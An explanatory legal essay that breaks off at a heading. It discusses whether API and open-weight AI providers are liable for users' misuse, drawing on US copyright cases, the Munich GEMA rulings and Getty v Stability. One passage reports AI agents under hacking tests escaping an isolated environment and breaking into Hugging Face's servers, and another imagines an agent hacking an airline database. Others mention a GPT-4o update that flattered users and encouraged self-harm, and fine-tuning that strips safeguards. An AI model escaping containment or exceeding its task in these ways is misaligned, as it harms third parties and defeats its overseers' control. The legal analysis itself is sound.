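# Secondary Liability of AI Model Providers for Their Users' Misuse

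## Secondary liability and the two kinds of model provider

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed directly. For example, if a band plays songs in a dance hall without the copyright owners' permission, the band is the direct wrongdoer. American courts have also held venue owners liable for such performances, reasoning that the owners profited from them and could have stopped them. This example comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

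Companies that offer generative AI models, which produce text, images or sound on request, now face a version of the hall owner's problem. Some run the model on their own computers and sell access to it, so they closely resemble the hall owner. Others publish the model for anyone to download. They are more like the maker of the guitars, although a model, unlike a guitar, may already have been trained on the songs.

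Secondary liability requires that someone else committed a direct wrong. If a band has a licence to perform a song, the owner of the hall is not secondarily liable for the performance. In *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Atkinson and Morrison (2024) write that a company that hosts a model and charges for it might be vicariously liable, but only if somebody else infringed. A claim that the company itself broke the law, for example by copying books for training or releasing a carelessly made product, is a claim of direct liability and needs no other wrongdoer.

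### Why claimants sue the intermediary

The obvious person to sue for misuse is the user who committed it. Copyright owners do sue individuals, but Justice Clarence Thomas observed that pursuing them one by one "does little to stem the tide". He was writing in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a case about an internet provider whose subscribers shared music. Individual infringers are also hard to identify. An internet provider can match an IP address to a subscriber's account, but if the subscriber is a coffee shop, the address doesn't show which customer downloaded the song.

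Copyright owners also have a financial reason to sue a distributor rather than its users. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, which few individual file-sharers could pay even once. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. Grokster* (2005), a file-sharing case, the Supreme Court accepted that when a great many people use a product to infringe, suing its distributor may be the only practical option.

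All of this applies to AI at least as strongly. A scam caller may work from another country under a false name, and a person who alters a model to make illegal pictures has good reason to post it under a pseudonym. The AI company has an address, a legal department and a bank account, but none of that makes it blameworthy. In *Grokster* the justices described a trade-off in which stronger protection for artists may discourage new technology. American courts have tried to balance the two through the doctrines of secondary liability.

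### Three doctrines that judges made

In copyright, a party is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement, even if it knew nothing about it. A party is contributorily liable if it helps someone else infringe and, since *Cox*, only if it intended its service to be used to infringe. That intent can be proved by showing either inducement, which means promoting unlawful use through clear words or acts of encouragement, or that the service is tailored to infringement, which means it has no substantial lawful use.

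Congress wrote none of these rules into the Copyright Act, which does not "expressly render anyone liable for infringement committed by another", as the Supreme Court said in 1984 and has repeated since. Judges developed them from older law. Vicarious liability grew out of employer's liability, the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their workers commit on the job. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the passage in *Gershwin v. Columbia Artists* (1971) where a federal appeals court traced that origin. The contributory infringement rules borrow from patent law, where Congress did put the standards in a statute.

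Judges created these doctrines, so courts have no statutory definition to apply to AI models and must reason by analogy from cases about dance halls, video recorders and file-sharing software. Judges can also narrow the doctrines, as they did in *Cox*. The Congressional Research Service expects that decision to make it harder for copyright owners to hold AI companies liable for what their users do.

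The three doctrines also apply only to copyright. For fraud or invasion of privacy, a claimant would more likely turn to aiding and abetting, the general rule that makes people liable for knowingly and substantially assisting another's wrong.

### How a request travels through an API

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a supply chain in which a developer trains a base model, somebody (perhaps a different company) adapts it, and somebody deploys it as a service with an interface that ordinary people can use. Before deployment, only experts with a lot of computing power can do anything with the model.

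An API provider keeps the model's weights to itself and gives customers access through an application programming interface, a channel that lets one program send requests to another. A customer opens an account, receives a secret key and pays for use. The customer's software sends the key and a prompt, the instruction to the model, to the provider's servers, which run the model and send back text, a picture or a sound file.

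Because the model runs on machines that the provider operates or rents, the provider can intervene while people use it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. The logs cover its text, image-generation and speech services. For its GPT-5 models, OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk. If a customer organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, it gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access. OpenAI can also delay an answer while it runs a further check, and withhold the answer if the check fails. It currently blocks individual users in this way over suspicious biology or chemistry requests, and has a similar scheme for cybersecurity. These controls are not evidence that anyone at OpenAI is watching for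 film characters or scam scripts.

Providers do use their power to exclude people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal. The company can ban accounts for any breach of its policies, including its rules on which regions it serves, so the total is not a count of unlawful uses.

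An API provider's own contracts partly determine what it knows about misuse, which complicates any legal test based on knowledge. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its monitoring logs if they make their own users follow its policies. It still scans the images these customers upload and keeps any that may show child sexual abuse. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, Amazon and not Anthropic processes the data, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic has begun to keep some data for 30 days even from organisations that had arranged for it to keep none.

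### What happens when a developer publishes the weights

An open-weight provider puts the model's weights online, where anyone can download them and run them on a computer they own or rent. Prompts and outputs stay on that computer. The developer receives no logs or fees, and the user can delete any content filter shipped with the model.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a company can open a closed model later, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b,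 an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month, because existing copies would go on working even if OpenAI took down its own.

People who hold the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data, can add abilities or remove safeguards, either intentionally or by accident. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that a legitimate improvement can also make a model more useful for harm, and Tse and colleagues report that even harmless, commonly used training data can weaken safeguards. Developers have tried to make models that resist deliberate tampering, with modest results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid such protections.

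API providers also sell fine-tuning as a service, but the training runs on their machines, where they can inspect it or shut it down. Running and altering the largest open models takes substantial hardware and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But image generators have already proved easy enough to alter, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

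An open-weight developer can still take steps against misuse, but only before it publishes the file. It can keep dangerous material out of the training data, and some evidence suggests this makes a model harder to misuse. Casper and colleagues find that this works better for whole fields of technical knowledge, such as the biology behind dangerous pathogens, than for simple habits like refusing harmful requests, and one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. The developer can also release the model in stages, first giving a limited group access and watching what they do with it.

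The table sets out what each provider can see, stop, withdraw and earn.

| Provider and stage | See | Stop | Withdraw | Earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API provider, before release | Its own tests and any trial users | Harmful training data; the launch itself | The whole model | Nothing from the public yet |
| API provider, after release | Prompts and outputs, often in logs for about 30 days; less under no-logging contracts or through another company's cloud | A request, an account, sometimes one end user | The model, or one version of it, for every customer; not outputs already delivered | Fees for use, lawful or not |
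| Open-weight provider, before release | Its own tests and any trial users | Harmful training data; the launch itself | The whole model | Nothing from the public yet |
| Open-weight provider, after release | Download counts, and whatever users choose to publish | Nothing on other people's computers | Its own download page, not existing copies | Nothing from a free download or from later use |

The two rows are identical before release. All the differences between the providers follow from the decision to keep the weights private or publish them. That decision distinguishes models more than companies, since OpenAI has done both. The developer and the API provider can also be different companies. If a cloud company runs someone else's open weights and charges for access, the cloud company is the API provider, and the original developer sees no more of the traffic than it would if a hobbyist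 were running the model at home.

### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases cover most of the issues. In each, someone other than the provider sets out to do something unlawful that the provider has neither advertised nor encouraged.

In the image case, a paying API customer generates pictures of a film studio's character and sells them. The prompts may name the character, the pictures pass through the provider's servers, and the provider earns a fee on the requests. This case is the closest of the four to the dance hall. The customer's prompts could also matter most here, since Lee and colleagues note that a provider's secondary liability can depend on them.

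The fraud case also involves a paying API customer, who uses one model to write scripts for scam calls and another to voice them. No copyright is at stake, so the copyright doctrines do not apply directly. The provider may hold the script and the audio, but it would have trouble recognizing the fraud because it does not carry the calls, and a script in which a bank's security officer asks a customer to confirm details could just as well be staff training material.

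In the fine-tune case, a stranger downloads free weights, trains them to make unlawful images and shares the result. The provider has no account to close and no payment to refund, and it may never learn that the altered version exists. Other people then download that version and make their own images, so there are several direct wrongdoers, most of whom have never dealt with the provider.

The hosted-app case falls between the others. A deployer, meaning a business that builds a provider's model into its own product, offers an app to the public, and some of the app's users misuse it. All their requests reach the provider under the deployer's single account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that deployers attach a scrambled identifier for the individual user to each request and require people to register and log in, but the identifiers are optional. In its cybersecurity rules, OpenAI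 warns that it may suspend the whole organisation if a deployer sends no identifiers, and may suspend only the user concerned if the deployer does send them. Without identifiers, the provider must either cut off every honest user of the app or leave the dishonest ones connected. Even with identifiers, the provider doesn't know who the user is, and it relies on the deployer to keep a blocked user from returning under a new account.

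A liability test that depends on control will tend to reach the API provider and miss the open-weight provider. That may be fair, since the open-weight provider cannot stop the stranger in the fine-tune case. It may also be perverse, because the provider gave up the power to stop anyone when it published its weights, and a company could publish its weights specifically to avoid liability.

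## Who commits the wrong: the user, the provider or the model

In the dance hall cases, the band clearly performed the songs, but it is harder to say who makes a picture when a user types a few words and a provider's computers generate it. If the user makes it, the provider can be secondarily liable at most. If the provider makes it, the copyright owner can sue the provider as the direct wrongdoer and doesn't need a secondary doctrine. The model can't be the wrongdoer, because the law does not treat software as a person who can owe damages.

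### The volitional-conduct rule

Direct copyright infringement in the United States requires no guilty mind, so someone who copies a photograph without knowing that anybody owns it has still infringed. Applied literally, this would make every internet provider an infringer, since its machines copy whatever passes through them. American courts avoid that result with the volitional-conduct rule, under which direct liability depends on who caused the copy to be made. Despite its name, the rule has little to do with wanting to infringe.

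The rule that direct liability needs "some element of volition or causation" comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal case in California. A user had posted Church of Scientology texts to an online discussion group, and the computers of Netcom, an internet access company, copied them automatically. The judge held that this element is missing when somebody else merely uses a company's system to make a copy. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York applied similar reasoning to Cablevision, a cable company that stored programmes on its own servers whenever customers pressed "record". The court held that the customers made those recordings, and it distinguished asking an employee to copy something from giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically.

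Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), compared a copy shop with a video-on-demand service. A copy shop does not infringe when a customer photocopies a famous photograph, because the customer chose the photograph. A video-on-demand service also responds automatically to its customers, but it chose the films. The majority held Aereo directly liable for streaming broadcast television, mainly because it closely resembled a cable company, but added that a user's part in selecting content might matter for other services. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* that the volitional-conduct rule had survived *Aereo*.

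### Who causes a prompted output

A provider can argue that its customers are like Cablevision's, because the customer decides what to ask for and the software responds without any employee looking at the request. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, makes roughly this argument against Disney, Universal and the other studios that sued it in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) reports that the company argues its tool creates new works in response to prompts and that it can't actively police tens of millions of users. The article also quotes Randall McCarthy, an intellectual property lawyer, who says the output may not be the finished work, since users can keep changing it.

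The copy shop comparison is flawed because the shop's customer brings the original, while somebody who types "Mickey Mouse" supplies only two words. Copyright protects the drawing, which comes out of a model that the provider trained. Robert Rosenberg, another lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that "Midjourney created the work", whereas YouTube only hosts what its users upload. On this view the provider looks more like the video-on-demand service, but that comparison is imperfect too, because a video service picks each film, while a developer may have collected billions of pictures without looking at any particular one.

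Lee and colleagues describe a supply chain with eight stages, from the creation of the original works through training and deployment to the generation of outputs and the developer's later adjustments. Most users see only the generation stage. Different companies may make the choices at the other stages, and Lee and colleagues deliberately don't settle which of them should be liable. But copying can happen at several stages, so a court has to ask who caused each copy. The developer plainly made the copies in its training data, but the two sides disagree about who made the file that appears on the user's screen.

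In most of these disputes, who committed the wrong should probably depend on the prompt. A user who pastes in a chapter of a novel and asks for it back has caused the copy, just as someone using a photocopier does. A user who asks for a cheerful plumber in a red cap and gets Nintendo's Mario has not chosen a protected work. The hard case is when the user names the character, because the user selects the work and the provider supplies the expression. American courts have yet to settle it. *AI and copyright*, a mid-2026 survey by the law firm Clifford Chance, found no final US decision on liability, even at first instance. Clifford Chance thinks it will often be straightforward to determine who acted when people run a model on their own devices, which helps open-weight providers.

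### The Munich court's answer

The Munich Regional Court (Landgericht, or LG) decided this question against the provider in November 2025. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, and the court ruled largely in its favour. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of a named song, then for its chorus or first verse, without letting it search the web. ChatGPT produced recognisable lyrics, sometimes mixed with invented lines. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on those songs.

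OpenAI argued that users were responsible, since the chatbot produces nothing without a prompt. "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this," the court replied (Euronews, 2025). OpenAI had selected the training data, run the training and designed the models, while the prompts were simple and dictated no content. The court also refused to treat OpenAI as an intermediary, such as a hosting platform or equipment maker. Under European law, courts consider additional factors before holding an intermediary liable, including how central its role was and whether it acted deliberately. OpenAI wanted the court to apply those factors, but the judges answered that they exist to extend liability to people who did not commit the act themselves, so they cannot excuse someone who did. The judges added that OpenAI would have been liable even under those factors, because it had known about memorisation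 since at least 2021.

Under the ruling, the provider is not responsible for every infringing output, because control over the act can pass to a user who provokes one. Simple prompts don't amount to provocation. But for some of the tests, GEMA's lawyers had set up custom agents and described them as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them in full. The court still attributed the results to OpenAI, and that part of the ruling may be vulnerable on appeal.

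In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, a music generator, which had argued that its outputs came mainly from the claimant's own prompts, according to the law firm CMS. OpenAI had appealed in early December 2025, as MME (2026) reports, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described the OpenAI case as still under appeal in August. The European Union's highest court is considering a related case about Google's Gemini chatbot, which retrieves press articles from the web while answering. Its adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, concluded in November 2026 that such answers can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), but his opinion does not bind the judges.

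### When the weights are a copy

Copyright owners have a second route to direct liability, which does not depend on what users do. Some models memorise parts of their training data closely enough to reproduce them. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed", even if people need a machine to perceive the work. If a file of weights contains a song in this sense, the developer made a copy by training the model and distributes copies by publishing it, so an open-weight provider would infringe as soon as it released the model.

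The Munich court (LG München I) accepted the first half of this argument under German law. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording and still counts as a copy, and to a kind of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. It held that GEMA did not have to show where in the weights the lyrics were stored, and that a copy exists even if extracting the lyrics takes full access to the model's parameters. Open-weight providers give everyone that access. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in both the models and their outputs or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, as the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports. In the second case it went further and ordered Suno to stop offering the model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*.

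The English High Court reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also in November 2025. Getty, a photo agency, had sued the company behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator. By trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. The court therefore never decided who is responsible under copyright law for the images Stable Diffusion generates at a user's request. The remaining claim was for "secondary infringement", which in English law means importing or dealing in infringing copies and so differs from secondary liability in the American sense.

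Getty argued that a model could be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy, because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. It did not claim that the model contained its photographs. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal*, the judge disagreed because an infringing copy has to be a copy. Adde (2026) reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored any copies. The GEMA and Getty rulings contradict each other less than their results suggest, because GEMA could show lyrics on a screen, while the English judge had no evidence that the model had memorised any specific photograph.

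The High Court has since given Getty permission to appeal on a point that it said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). In *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), Pinsent Masons expected the Court of Appeal to hear the case in November 2026. If Getty wins, the result will reach further than the Munich rulings, because a claimant could bring a claim over a model that has memorised nothing.

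American judges have touched on the point only in passing. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the court assumed that the model kept "compressed" copies of books. Clifford Chance reads the decision as treating this as irrelevant if filters prevented users from ever receiving those copies. An open-weight provider can't rely on that, since users can delete the filters. *Kadrey v. Meta* is more useful to such a provider. Meta had trained its Llama models not to repeat their training data, and even with prompts designed to extract text, its expert got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the claimants' books. That protection is in the weights, so every downloaded copy includes it, although further fine-tuning might weaken it.

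The theory also requires a claimant to show that the model reproduces each particular work. Models tend to memorise text that appears on many websites, so a model could easily be a copy of a hit song but not of an obscure one.

### Harm that no user asked for

In the cases so far, someone wanted the output, but AI systems can also cause harm that nobody requested. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns harm of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with limited human direction, when the agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The state alleges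 that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face said that they accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The broadcaster KQED points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to break into another company.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

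Secondary liability does not fit these facts because no customer sent a prompt, so there is no second person whose wrong OpenAI could answer for. Aiding and abetting requires someone to aid, vicarious copyright liability requires an infringer to supervise, and inducement requires someone to encourage. Employer's liability looks closer, since the agents were doing OpenAI's work when they went wrong, but it requires a worker who committed a wrong, and the law does not recognise an AI agent as someone who can commit one. California therefore accuses OpenAI of its own misconduct, a theory closer to negligence than to platform law.

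The same gap could arise with paying customers. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a cheap flight and the agent breaks into an airline's database. The customer asked for something lawful and didn't intend to hack anyone, so the customer has committed no wrong for which the provider could be secondarily liable. Direct copyright infringement, however, doesn't require intent. Someone who asks for a picture of a plumber, gets Mario and publishes it may be a direct infringer without knowing it, and the provider may then face a secondary claim over harm that its user never requested.

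### The four test cases

In the image case, the customer is a direct wrongdoer regardless of who made the pictures, because selling infringing copies is itself an infringement. The studio can therefore bring a secondary claim against the API provider for the sales. It can also argue that the provider is directly liable for making the pictures and, if it can show that the model memorised its drawings, that the model's weights are copies.

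In the fraud case, the caller tells the lies and takes the money, and the provider makes no statement to the victim. Any claim against the provider that depends on the caller's fraud therefore has to be secondary, through aiding and abetting.

In the fine-tune case, the stranger and the people who download the altered version are the direct wrongdoers. A claimant can in principle bring a secondary claim against the original developer over any image, if they can prove that someone made it unlawfully and can meet the other tests for secondary liability. The developer trained the base model but took no part in the later training or in making any image. Its main risk of direct copyright liability is that the weights it published may already have contained protected works.

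In the hosted-app case, both the app's user and its deployer can be direct wrongdoers. Usually the user misuses the model. But the deployer writes instructions that the model receives with every request, and if those instructions tell it to draw a studio's characters, there is a strong argument that the deployer caused the copies. The provider may then be secondarily liable for the deployer's wrong, the user's, or both.

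### Pleading that the user did it

A provider can defend against a direct liability claim by arguing that the user committed the wrong. If that defence succeeds, it also supplies the direct wrongdoer, other than the defendant, that a secondary claim first requires. Copyright owners can prepare for this by pleading direct and secondary liability in the alternative.

Before *Cox*, an API provider took a risk by arguing that its users make the outputs, because a company that knew of a customer's infringement and kept serving them could face a claim for material contribution. Contributory infringement now requires intent, which Clifford Chance expects to be difficult to show against general-purpose chatbots. American providers therefore have more reason to argue that their users make the outputs. A similar claim, that somebody else created the content, matters under Section 230, the American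 statute that protects websites from liability for what others post.

Arguing that the user caused the output can still hurt an API provider on vicarious liability, which requires no intent. To prove it, the provider will want to show the court the prompt, which it will usually find in its own logs. The copyright owner can then use those logs as evidence that the provider was able to see what the user was doing. An open-weight provider has no such logs and little need for them, since the copying took place on someone else's computer.

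## The right and ability to supervise

An API provider's logs help a copyright owner because the first half of the test for vicarious liability, the right and ability to supervise, depends on what the defendant could have prevented. Supervision is harder to recognise when the infringer is a tenant, a contractor or a stranger on the internet than when they are an employee of the defendant, and American judges have spent about sixty years working out how much control over non-employees is enough.

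### Record counters, flea markets and Napster

H. L. Green owned a chain of shops and let another company, Jalen, run the record department in twenty-three of them. Jalen sold bootleg copies of hit songs. Green did not know about the bootlegs and took no active part in selling them, but in *Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. v. H. L. Green Company* (1963), Judge Irving Kaufman held Green liable. Jalen's employees had to follow Green's rules, Green could dismiss any of them, and Green kept 10% or 12% of the department's sales.

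Kaufman drew on two lines of older cases. In one, courts had excused a landlord who charged a fixed rent, knew nothing of the infringement and did not supervise the tenant. In the other, they had held dance hall owners liable, even when a self-employed bandleader chose the songs. Kaufman thought Green was more like the dance hall owners. Green had the power to police Jalen, and liability would encourage Green to use it. Kaufman also worried that if Green won, big stores would set up "dummy" concessions and ignore infringement while profiting from it.

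In *Fonovisa, Inc. v. Cherry Auction, Inc.* (1996), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered whether the operator of a Fresno flea market could be liable for its vendors' sales of counterfeit recordings. The vendors rented booths by the day, and the sheriff had seized more than 38,000 counterfeit recordings in a raid. The lower court had compared the operator to an absentee landlord and dismissed the case. Judge Mary Schroeder revived it, reasoning that the operator could throw out any vendor at any time for any reason, and so could control what vendors did on its premises.

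Napster, a service that helped people copy music from one another's computers, reserved much the same right in its terms, which allowed it to close accounts "with or without cause". In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) the Ninth Circuit held that the record companies would probably prove that Napster had control, and that a company with such a right must use it "to its fullest extent" to escape liability. The amount of traffic did not excuse Napster, although by its own account its users were copying as many as 10,000 files a second.

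The court limited the duty to what Napster's system could do. The music stayed on users' computers, and Napster's software did not read the files beyond checking their format. Napster had an index of file names, which users had typed and sometimes misspelled. Napster could search that index as easily as the record companies could, so it had to police the index. The court told the trial judge to narrow an order that had made Napster responsible for preventing every infringing copy on the system. It also required the record companies to notify Napster of the works and files concerned before Napster had to block them.

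### Power over somebody else's website

In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that Google was probably not vicariously liable for websites in its image search results that showed stolen copies of Perfect 10's copyrighted photographs. Google did not control those sites. It could drop a site from its results or end its advertising contract with the site, but the site would go on showing the pictures. Google also had no technology that could compare every image on the web with every copyrighted one.

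The Ninth Circuit now requires that the defendant have both "a legal right to stop or limit the directly infringing conduct" and the practical ability to do so. The legal right usually comes from a contract or from owning the premises. Practical ability depends on what the defendant can detect and prevent.

Perfect 10 also sued the credit card networks through which people paid for the stolen pictures. The networks' rules required banks to drop merchants who engaged in certain illegal activities, and Perfect 10 had sent notices about the infringing sites. In the Ninth Circuit's *Perfect 10 v. Visa International* (2007), the majority accepted for the sake of argument that the networks knew of the infringement and could have stopped processing the payments. It still rejected the claim, because a website without card payments would earn less but could keep copying. The majority did not consider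 the "mere ability to withdraw a financial carrot" to be control. It distinguished the networks from Napster, which people had used to find and copy music, because no photographs were copied through the payment systems. A dissenting judge thought payment was an essential step in the infringement.

The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.20 Secondary Liability* now distinguishes controlling an infringement from merely affecting it. Its commentary, which the court revised in December 2025, adds that the defendant's actual ability at the time of the infringement is what counts, a point that is important for open-weight providers.

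### Disney's contractor

For its 2017 film *Beauty and the Beast*, Disney hired a visual effects company, Digital Domain 3.0, which recorded the actors' faces with software called MOVA. An affiliate of Digital Domain had bought MOVA from someone who had no right to sell it. The real owner, Rearden, sued Disney, and a jury awarded Rearden about $250,000 in damages. The trial judge set the verdict aside, reasoning that Disney could not control an infringement it had no practical means of identifying.

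The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Rearden, LLC v. Walt Disney Pictures* (Koh, 2025). Disney had the legal right to supervise Digital Domain because its contract allowed it to receive weekly reports, review work in progress and end the contract for infringement. There was also enough evidence that Disney had the practical ability to supervise. Two Disney representatives attended every session in which Digital Domain used MOVA. Digital Domain was one of four effects vendors on the film and received $31 million. A trade newspaper had reported the licensing dispute a month before Disney signed the contract, and Rearden's copyright notice appeared on computers on the set.

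Disney argued that it had used more than 200 vendors on the film and could not check all their software. It also pointed out that nobody knew for certain who owned MOVA until a court decided, five months after the film came out. Koh replied that a jury should decide whether a company can supervise that many vendors, and that a defendant only needs to be able to recognise that conduct is potentially infringing. Otherwise vicarious liability would disappear whenever somebody disputed who owned a work or had a serious fair use defence.

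Koh left open whether vicarious liability always requires an ability to identify specific infringements. *Amazon* and similar cases suggest that it does. But the doctrine grew out of employers' liability, which rests on the relationship between employer and worker, and Koh saw some tension between that history and a narrow focus on particular acts. If the relationship is enough, an AI provider's contract with a user and its power to close the account may establish control. If the provider must also be able to identify infringements, a court has to examine how well its filters work.

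*Rearden* makes it harder for a defendant to end a case early. Bach (2025), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Cautionary Note For Studios In The AI Age*, notes that control depends so heavily on the facts that courts often can't decide it until late in a lawsuit. A month after the ruling, the trial judge in a related suit over two *Avengers* films dismissed the direct and contributory infringement claims against Disney's parent company but let the vicarious claim continue (Bloomberg Law, *Disney Whittles Away Claims in Avengers Face-Tech Software Suit*, 2025).

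One vicarious claim about AI failed at the start. Authors and artists who accuse Google of training its models on their work also sued its parent company, Alphabet, arguing that it had "control authority" over Google and could have imposed copyright rules. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, a federal court in California permanently dismissed that claim because the claimants had not alleged that Alphabet helped choose the training data or had any technical means of detecting the copying. The reasoning is a little odd, since a parent company can presumably order its subsidiary to stop. But the court was also protecting the ordinary rule that a parent isn't liable for its subsidiary's wrongs merely because it owns the subsidiary. Disney's supervision of Digital Domain was far more specific than anything the claimants alleged about Alphabet. Sterne Kessler thinks the result could change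 if a parent approved the datasets itself.

### What an API provider can supervise

An API provider nearly always has the legal right to supervise its users. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have allowed it to suspend or close the account of anyone who breaks its rules or whose use could harm others, and Napster reserved a similar right. The provider also has practical means of supervision, including accounts, logs, classifiers and bans. The law firm Akerman lists similar features as signs that an AI company has enough control to be vicariously liable.

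The credit card companies won partly because no infringing picture passed through their networks. An API provider's computers receive the prompt, make the picture and send it out, so the provider can prevent the picture from being made by refusing the request. The provider therefore has more control than Napster had, since Napster could not open the music files.

Providers also publish evidence that could be used against them. In the Napster case, the trial judge thought the company's account of its improved methods for blocking users was close to an admission that it could police its service. A copyright owner could use Anthropic's 11.4 million account bans in the same way, though they show only that Anthropic can exclude people, not that it can recognise a film studio's character.

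Whether a provider can detect infringement depends heavily on the work. It can search prompts for "Mickey Mouse", as Napster could search its index for a song title, and it can check the finished picture. In 2007 the lack of image-recognition technology helped Google, but a company that sells an image generator in 2026 can hardly claim that software cannot recognise Mickey Mouse. A little-known illustrator has a weaker case, because no provider keeps a list of every drawing. The *Napster* court required the copyright owner to give notice first. If an illustrator sends the provider a set of drawings, the provider will find it much harder to say that it couldn't have looked for them.

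Midjourney's objection that it has too many users to police is only a partial answer. The *Napster* court imposed a duty to police a service with enormous traffic, and Koh treated the number of vendors as a jury question. But a flea market operator can walk past every stall, whereas nobody can read tens of millions of prompts, so a provider's practical ability to supervise depends on its software.

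An API provider has much less power over a picture after delivering it. In the image case, the provider can refuse to generate the next picture and close the account, but existing pictures stay on sale, just as the websites stayed up after Google dropped them. A studio suing the provider over the sales alone has a weaker argument on control than one suing over the copies made on the provider's servers. The studio therefore has good reason to plead that the customer infringed when it generated the picture.

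### Customers the provider can't see

Some customers arrange for the provider to keep no record of their prompts. The provider can't later reconstruct what such a customer did, and it may argue, as Napster did about the music files, that its system doesn't give it access. The argument is weak for misuse that software can recognise immediately, because the prompt still passes through the provider's computers, where a filter can check it without storing anything. OpenAI's image scans already cover such customers. Misuse that only becomes visible over weeks would be harder to catch this way.

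A court would probably also want to know why the provider keeps no records. A hospital has an obvious reason to ask for this arrangement, and the provider to agree to it. A provider that deleted its logs because they might show infringement would be in a different position. In *Napster* the court held that "turning a blind eye to detectable acts of infringement" for profit leads to liability, and the evidence included a document in which a co-founder mentioned the need to stay ignorant of users' real names.

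When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, the cloud company is usually the better target for a claim. With Claude on Bedrock, for example, Amazon has the customer's account and traffic, while Anthropic has a contract with Amazon. If Anthropic could only withdraw the model from Amazon, cutting off thousands of honest customers to stop one infringer, it would look more like the credit card networks. But a developer with a contractual right to receive abuse reports and demand that the cloud company suspend particular customers would be closer to Disney, which had the contractual power to intervene in its contractor's work. A developer that writes a strict contract to prevent misuse may therefore create the legal right a claimant will rely on.

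In the hosted-app case, the provider has a contract with the deployer and usually none with the app's users. But the legal test is about the right to stop or limit the infringing conduct, and the provider can refuse a request without knowing who sent it. It therefore has some control over what the app's users do, though less than the deployer, who can close a user's account and see what else the user has done. Supervision does not have to be exclusive. Green was liable for the record counter even though Jalen managed it from day to day.

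Repeat offenders are the weak point, because if the deployer sends no user identifiers, the provider can't tell whether fifty suspicious requests came from one person or fifty. The provider could require identifiers, but the Ninth Circuit's commentary distinguishes failing to change one's own operations from declining to use a power to stop other people. A provider can therefore argue that the test applies to its service as it is, and that it has no duty to redesign the service to gain more control.

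### A filter that is usually wrong

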